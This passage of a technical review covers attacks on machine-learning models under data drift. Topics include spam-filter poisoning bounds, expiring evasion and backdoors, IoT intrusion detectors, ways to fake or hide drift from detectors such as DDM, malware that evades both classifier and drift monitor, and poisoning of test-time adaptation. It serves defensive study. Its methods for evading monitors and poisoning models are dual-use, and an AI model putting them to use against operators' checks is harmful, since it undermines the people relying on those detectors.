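Zhang and colleagues' attacker knows the model but has to estimate the distribution of future examples from past ones. They measure the error by $\varepsilon$, the sum of the differences between the true and estimated probabilities, which lies between 0 and 2. If the running cost never exceeds $C$, an attacker who plans with the estimated distribution pays at most

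$$\frac{\gamma C\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

more than one who plans with the true distribution. Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

The total discounted cost can't exceed $C/(1-\gamma)$, and the bound on the shortfall is $\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ times that maximum. With $\gamma=0.9$, $C=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the bound is 9 and the maximum is 10, so the guarantee is almost useless. With $\gamma=0.99$, the value Zhang and colleagues used in their experiments, the bound exceeds the maximum, and so becomes useless, once $\varepsilon$ is above about 0.01.

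If the distribution never changes, more data reduces the error. For examples of $N$ distinct kinds, their theorem rests on the fact that after $n$ examples,

$$\varepsilon\le 2\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2^{N+1}}{\delta}}$$

with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. If there are only two kinds of message, 1,000 messages reduce $\varepsilon$ to about 0.1 with 95% probability, and 100,000 reduce it to 0.01. With 1,000 kinds and a discount factor of 0.99, the attacker would need almost 14 million examples before the bound ruled out anything.

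When the data drifts, old samples eventually stop improving an attacker's estimates. Suppose about half of the mail is spam, and the share rises by one percentage point every 1,000 messages. An estimate of the share from the last 100 messages is noisy, while one from the last 10,000 is outdated. By a rough calculation, the best compromise is about 1,200 messages, which leaves an error of about 0.035 however long the attacker watches. The bound is then about a third of the largest possible cost with $\gamma=0.9$, and more than three times that cost with $\gamma=0.99$.

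That error is only for today's mail. With a discount factor of 0.99, the attacker must plan several hundred messages ahead, and the proof assumes that they all come from the distribution the attacker is estimating now. Recurring drift may be easier to predict, since a spammer who has seen one tax season has some idea of what to expect from the next.

The attack can succeed even when its guarantee is weak. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, an attacker who had 1,000 clean examples at the start and kept replanning matched the clairvoyant attacker on most of the real datasets. Some attackers hardly need a forecast. If fake reports cost nothing, the competitor in the mail example does best to report every message as spam, whatever honest users do. An attacker who sees the model after each update can also correct for a bad forecast. But the experiments don't show that the attack works under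 drift, because Zhang and colleagues made each stream by drawing examples at random from a fixed dataset.

### Attacks that expire

An evasive input built for one version of a model may stop working after the next update. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* measured the effect of retraining alone by changing 10 bytes in malware files to evade one copy of the detector, then testing the files on a copy trained with a different random seed. The attack succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 90% when the attacker had the exact model.

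The remaining 35% success rate is still high for an attacker who can try again. If each file succeeded or failed independently, an attacker with five files would have an 88% chance of getting at least one through. Attackers can also train several surrogates and build files that fool all of them, which raised the success rate against the unseen copy.

Attacks lose more of their effect over several years. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) describes photographs altered to fool a group of leading image classifiers from 2015. The photographs also fooled other models of that time but had almost no effect on later ones. The later models included new designs, so this result is stronger evidence about the effect of years of research than about the effect of weekly retraining.

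Some people use a form of poisoning to protect their privacy. The tools Fawkes and LowKey slightly alter photos before the user posts them. A facial recognition system that trains on these photos should then fail to recognise the person in unaltered ones. Against the tools, one standard model had error rates of 55% to 77% for protected users, compared with 8% for others.

The protection didn't work against newer models. The April 2021 version of Fawkes caused errors on every photo with the model it targeted, but it failed against MagFace, released a month earlier. LowKey failed against a version of CLIP that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had adapted to faces. CLIP, an OpenAI image model, came out in the same month as LowKey. Since both models already existed when the tools appeared or were updated, some of what looks like protection expiring over time is a failure to transfer to an unfamiliar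 design.

Users can't repair the damage by updating the tool. In one test, half of a user's photos carried the original Fawkes changes and half carried the new ones. The error rate fell to 6% on the same model that the new version had fooled completely.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues explain this by the order of moves. The user has to alter a photo before posting it, and the company can choose its training method years later. Because faces change slowly, the company can even train only on photos from before the tools existed. Evasion reverses the order, since the operator deploys a model first and the attacker responds to it.

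Drift makes poisoning a model less hopeless. The operator of a fraud filter can't rely on transactions from five years ago, so they have to keep accepting new data, which an attacker can try to poison. A fake click on a recommender only needs to work while the model still reflects it.

Backdoors can also expire. *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) studied models that operators periodically fine-tune, or train further on new data. The backdoors faded until they no longer worked, and they faded sooner with more updates and larger learning rates. If a spammer plants an odd phrase in a filter and waits months to use it, the phrase may no longer work.

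Operators can try to train each new version of a model so that earlier attacks fail against it. *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning* (2024) proposes training successive versions with different hidden data distributions, chosen so that an attack on one version transfers poorly to the next. This defense gets harder with each release, because an attacker can use every earlier version to build the next attack.

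In network security, *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* reports that continuous retraining can make gradient-based evasion less effective, even if the operator doesn't train on adversarial examples. Its experiments used periodic retraining on recent data. An operator might gain some protection from updates that it needs anyway, but those updates also give attackers a way to poison the model.

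### Evasion against online models in IoT networks

In *Evasion Attacks on Cost-Utility-Based Adversarial Training for Online AutoML in IoT Networks* (September 2026), Nwokoye, Zaheer and colleagues attacked five kinds of intrusion detector that learn from each record as it arrives. They trained the detectors on IoTID20, a public dataset of traffic from cameras and other Internet of Things devices. Each detector uses either a single decision tree that grows as data arrives or a group of such trees that vote.

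The attacker can query the detector but can't see inside it. For each feature of a record, such as packet length, the attacker tries raising or lowering the value by 20% of its range, and keeps the change only if it makes the detector's answer wrong. The attack's budget is the maximum number of features the attacker can change.

Nwokoye and colleagues also tested adversarial training. The detector first learns from a clean record. The training program then alters a copy of that record to try to fool the updated detector, and the detector learns from the copy too. They give full results with and without this defence for two of the learners.

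| Learner | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Leveraging Bagging, ordinary training | 99.6% | 83.4% |
| Leveraging Bagging, adversarial training | 99.3% | 98.5% |
| Streaming Random Patches, ordinary training | 99.4% | 91.4% |
| Streaming Random Patches, adversarial training | 99.3% | 98.5% |

With adversarial training, the other three learners had accuracies under attack of between 93.3% and 96.3%, and these figures held at every budget from 10% of the features to all of them. Nwokoye and colleagues attribute this plateau to the attack's limited search. The attack stops once a single change has fooled the detector, and it discards any change that doesn't work by itself. It never finds combinations of changes that work only together, so a better attack could do more damage. At a budget of 5%, the attack had no effect, apparently because the budget didn't allow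 even one change.

The more basic limitation is that the models had stopped learning before the attack. Nwokoye and colleagues froze each final model and tested it on the same records it had already learned from. The study therefore measures how easily an attacker can fool the final model, but not whether an input that fools it would still work after the model had learned from more data. While the stream was running, the two adversarially trained models in the table also had lower and less stable accuracy than the ordinary ones, a drawback that the final scores hardly show.

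A real attacker would face further obstacles. The attack may use up to three queries per feature, but *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical* points out that outsiders can't normally see an intrusion detector's decisions. Nwokoye and colleagues also didn't check that the altered records could occur in real traffic, where some features must be whole numbers and features must be consistent with each other.

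A 2024 study by Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi has been cited as evidence that drift can affect evasion attacks unpredictably, usually making them more effective but occasionally less. Neither attackers nor operators can therefore count on drift, whether to help an attack or to make it stop working.

### Unknown dates and late labels

An attacker who doesn't know when the model will change may finish an attack too late. Suppose a spammer needs two days of tests to build an evasive message, and the filter retrains once a week on an unknown day. The filter has a 29% chance of retraining during the tests. If it retrains every two hours instead, 24 new versions appear in those two days, and the spammer has to build a message that evades all of them or finish much faster.

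The release date matters even more for semi-online poisoning. In the mail example, the competitor's best plan was to save all the fake reports for the end of the stream. If the provider releases the model seven honest verdicts later than the competitor expected, $\theta$ falls from 0.90 to 0.43 and the company's mail reaches the inbox. A competitor who doesn't know the date has to keep $\theta$ high until the release, which requires faking a much larger share of the verdicts.

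Some operators retrain on a fixed schedule, which an outsider may be able to guess. Others retrain when a drift detector raises an alarm, so the date depends on the data. The attacker may then need to consider the detector as well as the model. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) examines this combination for malware.

Late labels make it harder to adjust an attack. Suppose a fake report affects the filter only after six more verdicts. A competitor who waits until $\theta$ is just above 0.5 reacts too late. To be safe, they have to send the next report when $\theta$ is about 0.94, because all six verdicts might be honest. With a delay of seven verdicts, even a $\theta$ of 1 could fall below 0.5 before the report took effect.

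But late labels also slow down the operator. A new kind of card fraud can continue for weeks before the filter has a labelled example of it, so delay helps an attacker who only needs to evade the model, even though it hinders one who needs to steer it.

### Choices that the attacker can't revise

Mladenovic and colleagues consider an attacker who intercepts data between a self-driving car's sensors and its control system. Each reading passes only once, and the attacker must immediately decide whether to alter it. Altering every reading would probably alert a defence that tracks past inputs, so the attacker may alter only $k$ of the $n$ readings and wants to choose the most vulnerable ones.

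The attacker faces a version of the secretary problem, in which an employer interviews candidates in random order and must accept or reject each one on the spot. To fill a single post, the employer should reject the first 37% and then take the first candidate who is better than all of them. In a long series, this rule gets on average at least 37% of the best candidate's value. For the attacker, a candidate's value is the loss that the altered input would cause.

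Their algorithm, VIRTUAL+, extends the rule to $k$ choices. It watches the beginning of the stream without attacking and lists the $k$ highest values. After that, it attacks any input with a higher value than the lowest on the list, and the new value replaces that one. It stops when it has used its $k$ attacks. If it watches a fraction $\alpha$ of a long stream and $k$ is 2, it achieves on average at least

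$$\alpha^2(2\ln\alpha-3)+3\alpha$$

of the value that an attacker with full knowledge of the stream would get. The best choice is to watch about 38% of the stream, which guarantees 0.427. The guarantee rises to 0.457 for three attacks and 0.477 for four.

An outsider has to estimate the values with a surrogate. Mladenovic and colleagues prove that if each of the $k$ most vulnerable inputs has at least a probability $q$ of also being among the top $k$ on the surrogate, the guarantee is still at least $q$ times its original value. With two attacks and a $q$ of 0.5, it is at least 0.21.

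In experiments on shuffled images, the algorithm did far better than these minimums. With a one-step gradient attack, 1,000 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images fooled the target 59.2% of the time. VIRTUAL+ raised this to 85.2%, close to the 86.5% for an attacker who could rank the images by their true values.

The gain was much larger on adversarially trained models. When the attacker could alter 10 images of handwritten digits, choosing images at random succeeded 2.1% of the time and VIRTUAL+ succeeded 68.2% of the time. A model that resists almost all attacks on average can therefore be weak against an attacker who waits for the right input. However, both success rates include any images that the model would have misclassified without an attack.

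With a stronger, repeated gradient attack on ordinary digit classifiers, random choice fooled the target 67.9% of the time and VIRTUAL+ 49.7%, but the supposed upper limit was 49.6%. An upper limit shouldn't be lower than random choice, so these figures need checking before anyone relies on them.

The theory also assumes that inputs arrive in random order and that the target model stays fixed. If inputs become more vulnerable over time, the list from the watching phase sets too low a standard, and the attacker uses up the $k$ attacks too soon. If they become less vulnerable, the attacker may never see an input that meets the standard. Retraining after the watching phase can make the surrogate a worse guide to which inputs are vulnerable. Mladenovic and colleagues note that the attacker can choose the length of the stream, for example by acting only while the car is at a certain place. A short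 attack leaves less time for drift or for the operator to retrain the model.

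## Can natural drift be told apart from an attack?

Some operators retrain a model only when a drift detector raises an alarm. An attacker who can set off that alarm, or prevent it, has some control over when the model changes. The data alone may not be enough for the detector to tell an attack from ordinary drift. In the earlier example, a detector receives the same 60 spam labels whether a competitor faked them or users honestly reported a hijacked server. To tell the two apart, the operator needs outside information, such as labels from trusted staff, or an assumption about how attackers behave.

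Even when attackers are known to have caused a change, the right response depends on whether the new labels are correct. A spam filter should learn from users' accurate reports of newly worded spam, but not from a competitor's false reports. Michel, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis*, describe drift in the detection of network attacks as permanent and partly adversarial, because attackers adopt new tools while legitimate traffic changes too. An alarm triggered by any change attackers made would therefore sound most of the time.

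### Counting the model's mistakes

Many detectors monitor the model's error rate. Gama, Medas and colleagues (2004), in *Learning with Drift Detection*, introduced one of the most popular, the Drift Detection Method (DDM). After $i$ examples, let $p_i$ be the fraction that the model got wrong. If the true error rate is constant, chance variation gives $p_i$ a standard deviation of about

$$s_i=\sqrt{\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{i}}.$$

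DDM stores $p_{\min}$ and $s_{\min}$, the values at the point where $p_i+s_i$ was lowest. It then applies two thresholds:

$$\text{warning: } p_i+s_i\ge p_{\min}+2s_{\min},\qquad \text{drift: } p_i+s_i\ge p_{\min}+3s_{\min}.$$

After a drift alarm, the learner discards the old model and trains a new one using only the examples since the warning that preceded it. If the error rate falls again after a warning, the learner keeps the old model.

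Suppose the spam filter's error rate reaches its minimum of 5% after 1,000 messages. Then $s_{\min}$ is 0.0069, the warning threshold is 0.0638 and the drift threshold is 0.0707. The filter then gets 8% of the next 1,000 messages wrong. DDM gives a warning after about 330 of them, but it hasn't raised the drift alarm by the end, when the overall error rate is 6.5% and $p_i+s_i$ is 0.0705. If the errors continue at 8%, the alarm comes about 26 messages later, and the new model trains on the roughly 700 messages received since the warning. The delay is long because $p_i$ is an average over the whole period since the last drift, so the earlier good results partly hide the recent increase in errors.

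Gama, Medas and colleagues tested DDM on eight artificial streams and on records from an Australian electricity market, with no attacker in either case. On one artificial stream, a neural network finished with an error rate of 35% without DDM and 0.2% with it. A perceptron gained much less, and on three streams it did slightly worse with DDM. In predicting electricity price changes on the final day, a decision tree trained on all the data had an error rate of 18.7%, compared with 10.4% for one trained on the recent data that DDM selected.

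The Early Drift Detection Method (EDDM) instead tracks the distance between consecutive errors, counted in examples. According to *skmultiflow.drift detection.EDDM*, a manual page for the Python library scikit-multiflow, the detector adds two standard deviations to the average distance. It gives a warning when this total falls below 95% of its highest value, and a drift alarm when it falls below 90%. If errors occur independently, a rise in the error rate from 5% to about 5.6% would eventually trigger an alarm.

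Adaptive Windowing (ADWIN) keeps a window of recent results and searches for a point that splits it into two parts with clearly different averages. If it finds one, it drops the older part, so the window grows while the data are stable and shrinks after a change. Pears and Sakthithasan report that their later detector, which keeps a random sample of older data, raised fewer false alarms than ADWIN and needed much less computation.

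When these methods monitor errors, an attacker who fakes user reports can mislead the detector as well as the filter.

### Quiet attacks and false alarms

An attack can pass as slow drift. If the filter's error rate rose from 5% to 6% and stayed there, DDM would typically not even give a warning, however long the attack lasted. Over a million messages, an attacker could cause about 10,000 extra errors, possibly all in one company's mail. Gradual poisoning of anomaly detectors also relies on steps too small to look suspicious.

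An attacker can also fake drift. Suppose the filter's error rate is at its minimum of 5% after 1,000 messages, and a competitor gets the next 14 messages labelled falsely. If the filter classifies all 14 correctly, DDM counts 14 errors, giving a warning at the seventh and a drift alarm at the fourteenth. Under the published rule, the learner then discards its old model and trains a new one on the eight messages from the warning to the alarm, all of which have false labels. A practical system would probably require more examples before replacing a model, but the new model would still start without the 1,000 correctly labelled ones.

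The operator can make false alarms harder to cause by raising the drift threshold. At six standard deviations instead of three, the competitor needs 36 consecutive false labels instead of 14. But the real rise to 8% would then usually trigger no alarm. A fixed filter that rejects all unfamiliar data doesn't solve the problem either, because it also discards the legitimate examples that a model needs to follow drift.

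*Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) divides poisoning of this kind into two types. In one type, the instance-based attack, the attacker injects individual corrupted examples. These seldom cause a false alarm, but they can slow the model's adaptation to real drift, for instance by repeating an old pattern after it has ended.

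In a concept-based attack, the poisoned examples form a coherent pattern, such as hundreds of similar messages with the same false label. Outlier filters can miss these examples because they resemble one another. The attack can make the model adapt to a change that never happened, or hide a real change by reinforcing the old pattern.

Korycki and Krawczyk also describe a problem for operators who pay experts to label the most informative examples. Fake drift looks informative, so the experts waste time on it even if they label every example correctly.

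### Training a detector to resist poison

The detector that Korycki and Krawczyk propose is a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that compresses each example and tries to reconstruct it. The reconstruction error is

$$R=\sqrt{\sum_i(x_i-\tilde x_i)^2+\sum_k(y_k-\tilde y_k)^2},$$

where $x_i$ are the features, $y_k$ is 1 for the example's class and 0 for every other class, and a tilde marks a reconstructed value. The detector averages this error over each small batch and follows its trend. A statistical test then checks whether the earlier trend helps to predict the next one. If it doesn't, the detector raises a drift alarm.

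Limiting how much extreme examples can influence training makes the network harder to poison. So does adding a model of noise to each input, which lets the network switch off inputs that look corrupted.

Korycki and Krawczyk compared their detector with five others, including EDDM, on 12 streams, six of them artificial. Each detector decided when to update the same type of decision tree. In the instance-based tests, they gave between 5% and 25% of the examples a random wrong label. In the concept-based tests, they inserted between 10 and 100 artificial patterns of 250 examples each. They measured the damage by

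$$\frac{M_0-M_l}{M_0},$$

where $M_0$ is the performance on the clean stream and $M_l$ is the performance at poisoning level $l$. A fall in accuracy from 90% to 72% gives a loss of 0.2.

The new detector had the smallest loss on all 12 streams in the instance-based tests. With the other detectors, accuracy often approached random guessing as the amount of poison increased, and it fell even lower under the concept-based attacks. The new detector kept its advantage when only 5% to 30% of the examples had labels. Without the two protections, it was only slightly better than its competitors.

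However, the attacker in these tests was fairly weak. Korycki and Krawczyk distinguish attacks from noise by the attacker's intention to do damage and avoid detection, but randomly flipped labels are noise by that definition. The artificial patterns also didn't change in response to the detector. Korycki and Krawczyk further assume that attacks may come and go and usually make up a small part of the data, while real drift becomes increasingly common. A competitor who slowly increased the number of fake reports would fit their description of real drift.

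### Questionable poisoning rates

In *Online AutoML* (October 2026), Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang used poisoning rates so high that it is hard to learn much about drift detection from their results. They trained five tree-based intrusion detectors on IoTID20, the Internet of Things dataset used in the September study of evasion, and poisoned the training data by flipping labels or adding noise to features. They tested rates from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points but mainly report 40%, which they call mild, and 100%. Yet they cite earlier work in which rates of 2% to 5% did significant damage. Few outsiders could supply 40% of a network's training data, and at 100% the model has no clean data to learn from.

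One of the detectors was a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as data arrives. Its accuracy was 94.2% without poison, 94.2% with 40% of the labels flipped and 5.8% with all of them flipped. A model that always gives the most common label in its training data would have the same scores if 94.2% of the records belong to one class. Flipping 40% of all labels still leaves that class with 58.8% of them, so the model's answer stays the same, but flipping every label makes the other class more common and reverses the answer. The reported precision of 88.8% supports this explanation because it is almost exactly 0.942 squared, the value for a model that always chooses the larger class. The tree may therefore have learned very little that poison could damage, so its unchanged accuracy with 40% of the labels flipped may not show resistance to the attack.

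The results for adversarial training are also hard to interpret. The defence trains the model on extra, altered copies of the data, which it makes using the same poisoning attack it is being tested against. When that attack was label flipping, one adversarially trained detector had an accuracy of 11.2% without poisoning and 90.6% when every label was false. This is probably because flipping a false label restores the correct one, so the defence would add correct labels when the attacker had flipped everything and false labels when the data was clean.

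EDDM raised 13 alarms for the ordinary Hoeffding tree on clean data, 13 with 40% of the labels flipped and 10 with all of them flipped. An operator couldn't have recognised the attack from these counts. Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang also checked whether alarms coincided with poisoned examples, and found no overlap for flipped labels and a single match in some of the noise tests. But if every training example is poisoned, every alarm during training must coincide with a poisoned example. The lack of overlap for flipped labels suggests that the alarms came from other data or that the positions recorded for alarms and poisoned examples didn't correspond, so the low overlap isn't good evidence that EDDM misses poison.

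### Changes that a window comparison misses

Drift detectors can work without labels by comparing recent inputs with older ones, but they may then react to harmless changes, such as extra newsletters in December, and can also miss real drift. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, work out exactly which changes escape detectors that compare two windows of data.

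Suppose a fraction $f(t)$ of the mail at time $t$ comes from one source and the rest from another, and each source has its own typical content. The detector compares the average content of two windows. Even with unlimited data and an accurate measure of difference, it detects nothing if $f$ has the same average in both windows of every pair. For two adjacent windows of length $l$ that slide along the stream, this happens whenever

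$$f(t)=f(t+l).$$

A detector that compares each seven-day period with the one before therefore misses a regular Monday campaign, because every window contains one Monday's worth of it. Other choices of the older, reference window have different blind spots:

| Reference window | Drift that the detector misses |
|---|---|
| Slides along behind the current window | A pattern that repeats after each window length |
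| Stays fixed at the start of the stream | A repeating pattern with the same average as the reference period |
| Grows from the start of the stream | Changes within the initial reference period, if the mixture then stays at that period's average |

Hinder and colleagues built artificial streams of 1,000 points with such patterns and ran each test 500 times. On a periodic stream, the detector with two sliding windows found no significant difference in at least 90% of runs, while the detector with a growing reference window clearly detected the drift. The results matched the theory in 24 of the 25 combinations of stream and detector.

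These blind spots give an attacker less freedom than the word "adversarial" in the title suggests. They require the average content of the windows to stay the same, so a spammer who starts a new Monday campaign can still cause an alarm in the first week, when only one window contains it. After that, the pattern can continue unnoticed, which is a problem if the model forgets faster than the detector. For example, a filter that remembers only one day of mail would change every Monday, while the weekly comparison showed no drift.

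Using several detectors lets fewer patterns escape detection. A pattern that escapes both seven-day and five-day sliding windows has to repeat every day. The measure of difference must also be sensitive enough, because a test that examines each feature separately misses changes in how features occur together.

Hinder and colleagues also use a blind spot deliberately, to find leaks in a water network. Demand for water follows daily and weekly cycles, which change the pressure in the pipes even when there is no leak. Their detector reacted to weekends when it used one-day windows, but mainly to the leak when it used one-week windows. The operator can tell natural drift from a fault because the cycle is known in advance. An attacker who followed the same cycle would be harder to notice.

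### Looking for signs of an attacker

*Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) suggests that adversarial drift differs from natural drift in three ways. It changes only the malicious examples, it depends on the deployed model because the attacker probes that model first, and it makes the model less accurate. The paper covers evasion, so its description doesn't apply to a competitor who poisons a spam filter with false reports about legitimate mail.

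The Predict-Detect framework uses one model to make predictions and another to detect attacks. An attacker who tests messages against the service learns how to fool the prediction model. If the detection model relies on different evidence, such as the sender's history rather than the message's wording, the altered messages should make the two models disagree. The operator can measure disagreement without labels and obtain them only after an alarm. In simulated attacks, the framework detected drift that ordinary detectors missed when only some of the data was labeled, and it needed labels for less than 6% of the data on average.

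Natural drift can also cause disagreement, for example when a well-known shop starts writing in a new style. Disagreement is therefore a useful sign of an attack only if natural changes tend to affect both models in the same way, and operators would have to check this on their own data.

Sethi and Kantardzic also discuss attackers who know the training data so well that they can imitate legitimate examples perfectly. Retraining on the existing features is then useless, because malicious and legitimate examples look the same. They argue that operators should try to prevent such imitation even if doing so makes ordinary evasion slightly easier, because the model can recover from an attack that remains detectable.

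### Malware that has to pass two checks

*Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection* (Acharya and Zhang, 2026) tested whether altered malware could fool a classifier without causing noticeable drift in the classifier's scores. The attacker had full access to the classifier and altered lists of features instead of working programs. Larger changes let more malware evade the classifier but also produced stronger signs of drift.

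This trade-off is unavoidable with one of their drift measures, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the scores before and after the attack. The extra share of malware that passes as harmless is the gap at the classifier's threshold, so it can't exceed the statistic. In one test with very small changes, the statistic was 0.018, and penalising the size of the changes reduced it to 0.012. Neither attack triggered a drift alarm, but the first can have let through at most an extra 1.8% of the malware, and the second at most an extra 1.2%.

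These comparisons used only malware, whereas a real monitor usually receives malware mixed with harmless files. If altered malware makes up 1% of all files, even an attack that always succeeds changes the overall score distribution by at most 0.01. Attacks that alter a small share of files may therefore be hard to detect from the model's scores, even if they change each file a lot.

Yang and colleagues studied a system in which a neural network classifies each program as malware or harmless. Each month, a drift detector ranks individual programs by how unusual they are, and a human analyst checks the top 500. To succeed, malware has to be classified as harmless and stay out of the top 500.

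| | Bodmas (Windows programs) | Androzoo (Android apps) |
|---|---|---|
| Training period | January 2007 to September 2019 | 2019 |
| Malware and harmless programs in training | 4,741 and 17,565 | 4,542 and 40,947 |
| Test month | November 2019 | February 2020 |
| Malware and harmless programs in that month | 2,494 and 3,718 | 406 and 3,697 |
| Share that the analyst checks | 8% | 12% |

They tested two drift detectors. CADE uses an autoencoder trained to place programs of the same class close together and the two classes far apart. If a program lies at distance $d$ from the centre of a class, and the median distance for that class in training is $\tilde d$, its score for the class is

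$$\frac{\lvert d-\tilde d\rvert}{b\,\tilde d},$$

where $b$ is a constant. CADE takes the lower of the program's two class scores, so a program ranks as unusual only if it fits neither class well.

Transcendent calculates the fraction of training programs in the predicted class that are at least as atypical of that class as the new program. It multiplies this by 1 minus the corresponding fraction for the other class. If the fractions are 0.6 and 0.1, the score is $0.6\times0.9=0.54$. The programs with the lowest scores go to the analyst. In these tests, Transcendent measured how typical a program was by its distance from a boundary between the classes.

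The attacker knew 10% of the malware and 10% of the harmless programs in the training data, and used them to build surrogate models. The same alteration had to work on all the malware. To keep the programs working, the attacker could only increase feature values, and on Bodmas could change only 17 of the 2,381 features.

Larger changes generally worked better against the classifier alone. With one surrogate, the success rate on Bodmas rose from 77.7% to 97.6% when the limit on each feature's change was raised from a quarter of its range to half. But when CADE also checked the programs, larger changes could reduce the attacker's overall success. They produced feature values unlike those of normal programs, so CADE placed the altered malware far from the harmless class and sent it to the analyst.

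Transcendent responded differently because it measured distance from the boundary. Malware far on the harmless side could look typical even if it resembled no real harmless program. When Transcendent used the classifier's internal representation instead of a separate autoencoder, attacks that fooled the classifier were much more likely to get past the detector too. This supports the idea behind Predict-Detect that a second model should rely on different evidence.

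The system doesn't distinguish natural drift from an attack, since an analyst checks the most unusual programs whatever made them unusual. But the list always has 500 places, so in a month when many ordinary programs change, they may fill it and leave moderately unusual malware unchecked. An attacker could also submit odd but harmless programs to take up places, wasting experts' time in the way Korycki and Krawczyk describe.

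Yang and colleagues then tested clean-label backdoors. The attacker adds a trigger to harmless programs and uploads them to public collections where the operator gets training data. After retraining, malware with the same trigger should pass as harmless. With one surrogate, the attack's success rate against the Bodmas classifier alone rose from 87.1% with 100 poisoned programs to 91.3% with 1,000.

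When the drift detector used an autoencoder, however, more poison could lower the attacker's overall success. The autoencoder also has to reconstruct each program, so it must keep similar programs apart. Yang and colleagues explain that accumulating poisoned programs crowd the area around the centre of the harmless class, and the network then learns to place programs with the trigger further away. For the same attack on a small autoencoder, malware with the trigger was on average 1.15 units from that centre with 100 poisoned programs and 2.33 with 1,000. For a larger autoencoder, the distance fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.59. An operator therefore can't rely on this effect without testing the particular detector.

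The experiments cover one later month per dataset and a single retraining. On Androzoo, Yang and colleagues assume that the attacker can add any feature without breaking the app. They also assume that someone correctly labels every program added at retraining, although some tests add 4,000 programs, eight times as many as the analyst checks in a month.

Most importantly, every program added at retraining was poison. In real use, naturally drifted programs would also enter the training data. They could weaken the backdoor by giving the model clean recent examples, but they could also crowd the autoencoder further or push the attacker's programs down the analyst's list.

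## Do attacks work on neural networks that adapt during use?

Most of the proofs so far concern linear models and moving averages. In a neural network, the same weights help process every input, so those proofs don't carry over directly and the evidence comes mainly from experiments. Researchers have attacked two kinds of network that keep changing after their initial training. In test-time adaptation, a trained network updates itself on the unlabelled inputs it receives in use. In continual learning, a network trains on a series of labelled tasks.

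### How a network adapts without labels

Suppose a company trains a network to recognise objects in clear photos, and its customers then send foggy ones. Labelling foggy photos takes time, so the network adjusts itself to each batch of photos as it arrives. Many methods make this adjustment in the batch normalisation layers, which put the numbers inside the network on a common scale. For an internal value $z$, such a layer computes

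$$z'=\gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}}+\beta.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the value, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are a learned scale and offset, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. An ordinary network keeps using the mean and variance from its training photos. Fog changes the internal values, so the training mean and variance no longer match them.

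Test-time batch normalisation recalculates $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ from the current batch. TENT, a popular method, does this and also adjusts $\gamma$ and $\beta$ to make the network less uncertain. It measures uncertainty by the entropy

$$H=-\sum_j p_j\log p_j,$$

where $p_j$ is the probability that the network gives to class $j$. If the network gives an image a 60% chance of being a cat and 40% of being a dog, the entropy is 0.67. At 90% and 10% it would be 0.33. TENT takes one gradient step that lowers the average entropy of the batch, so it tends to make the network surer of "cat" whether or not the image shows one. The new mean and variance affect the current batch, and the new $\gamma$ and $\beta$ affect the next.

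Adaptation can improve accuracy greatly. In *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, Cong, He and colleagues (2023) took a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested it on photos with drastically altered contrast. It classified 19.2% of them correctly without adaptation and 84.3% after TENT had adapted it to 40 batches.

### A few extreme inputs in a batch

Batch statistics make each prediction depend on the other images in the batch. Suppose nine clean images produce the values −4, −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 at some point in the network, and a positive value after normalisation counts as evidence for "cat". The mean is 0 and the standard deviation is about 2.6, so with $\gamma=1$ and $\beta=0$, normalisation turns 4 into 1.55.

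An attacker now adds two images that each produce a value of 33, which raises the mean to 6 and the standard deviation to about 12.9. The values from all the other images are below the new mean. The 4 becomes −0.15, which removes all the evidence for "cat" even though the attacker hasn't changed anyone else's image.

*Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that exploits this weakness. The attacker knows the network's weights and can see the other users' images in the batch, as a malicious insider might. The attacker uses gradients to alter a few of their own images until the network gives one chosen image from another user a particular wrong label. In the main tests, the attacker could change the pixels of their own images without limit.

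The table gives the success rates against TENT with batches of 200 images. The three datasets are standard photo collections with artificial fog, blur, noise and similar damage added.

| Attacker's share of the batch | CIFAR-10-C (10 classes) | CIFAR-100-C (100 classes) | ImageNet-C (1,000 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | not reported | not reported | 75.7% |
| 5% | 23.2% | 26.4% | 98.7% |
| 10% | 45.7% | 72.8% | 100% |
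| 20% | 83.9% | 100% | not reported |

Wu and colleagues also tried to cause as many errors as possible across all the benign images. Controlling 10% of each ImageNet-C batch let the attacker raise TENT's error rate on these images from 45% to 75%. Controlling 20% of each CIFAR-10-C batch raised the rate from 10% to 27%.

Much of this damage wouldn't last, because test-time batch normalisation recalculates $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ for every batch, so the attacker's images stop affecting them once the batch is over. Wu and colleagues mostly ignored the slower changes to $\gamma$ and $\beta$ when they designed the malicious images. The attack therefore resembles evasion through other people's inputs more than poisoning, and the attacker's images have to be in the same batch as the victim's. A service could prevent that by giving each customer separate batches, although a customer with few images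 would then get unreliable estimates of $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$. If a car adapts only to images from its own cameras, an attacker would have to put something in front of those cameras.

### Poison that outlasts the batch

Other methods carry more from one input to the next. One of them, DUA, processes a single image at a time and keeps a running mean,

$$\hat\mu_t=(1-m_t)\,\hat\mu_{t-1}+m_t\,\mu_t,$$

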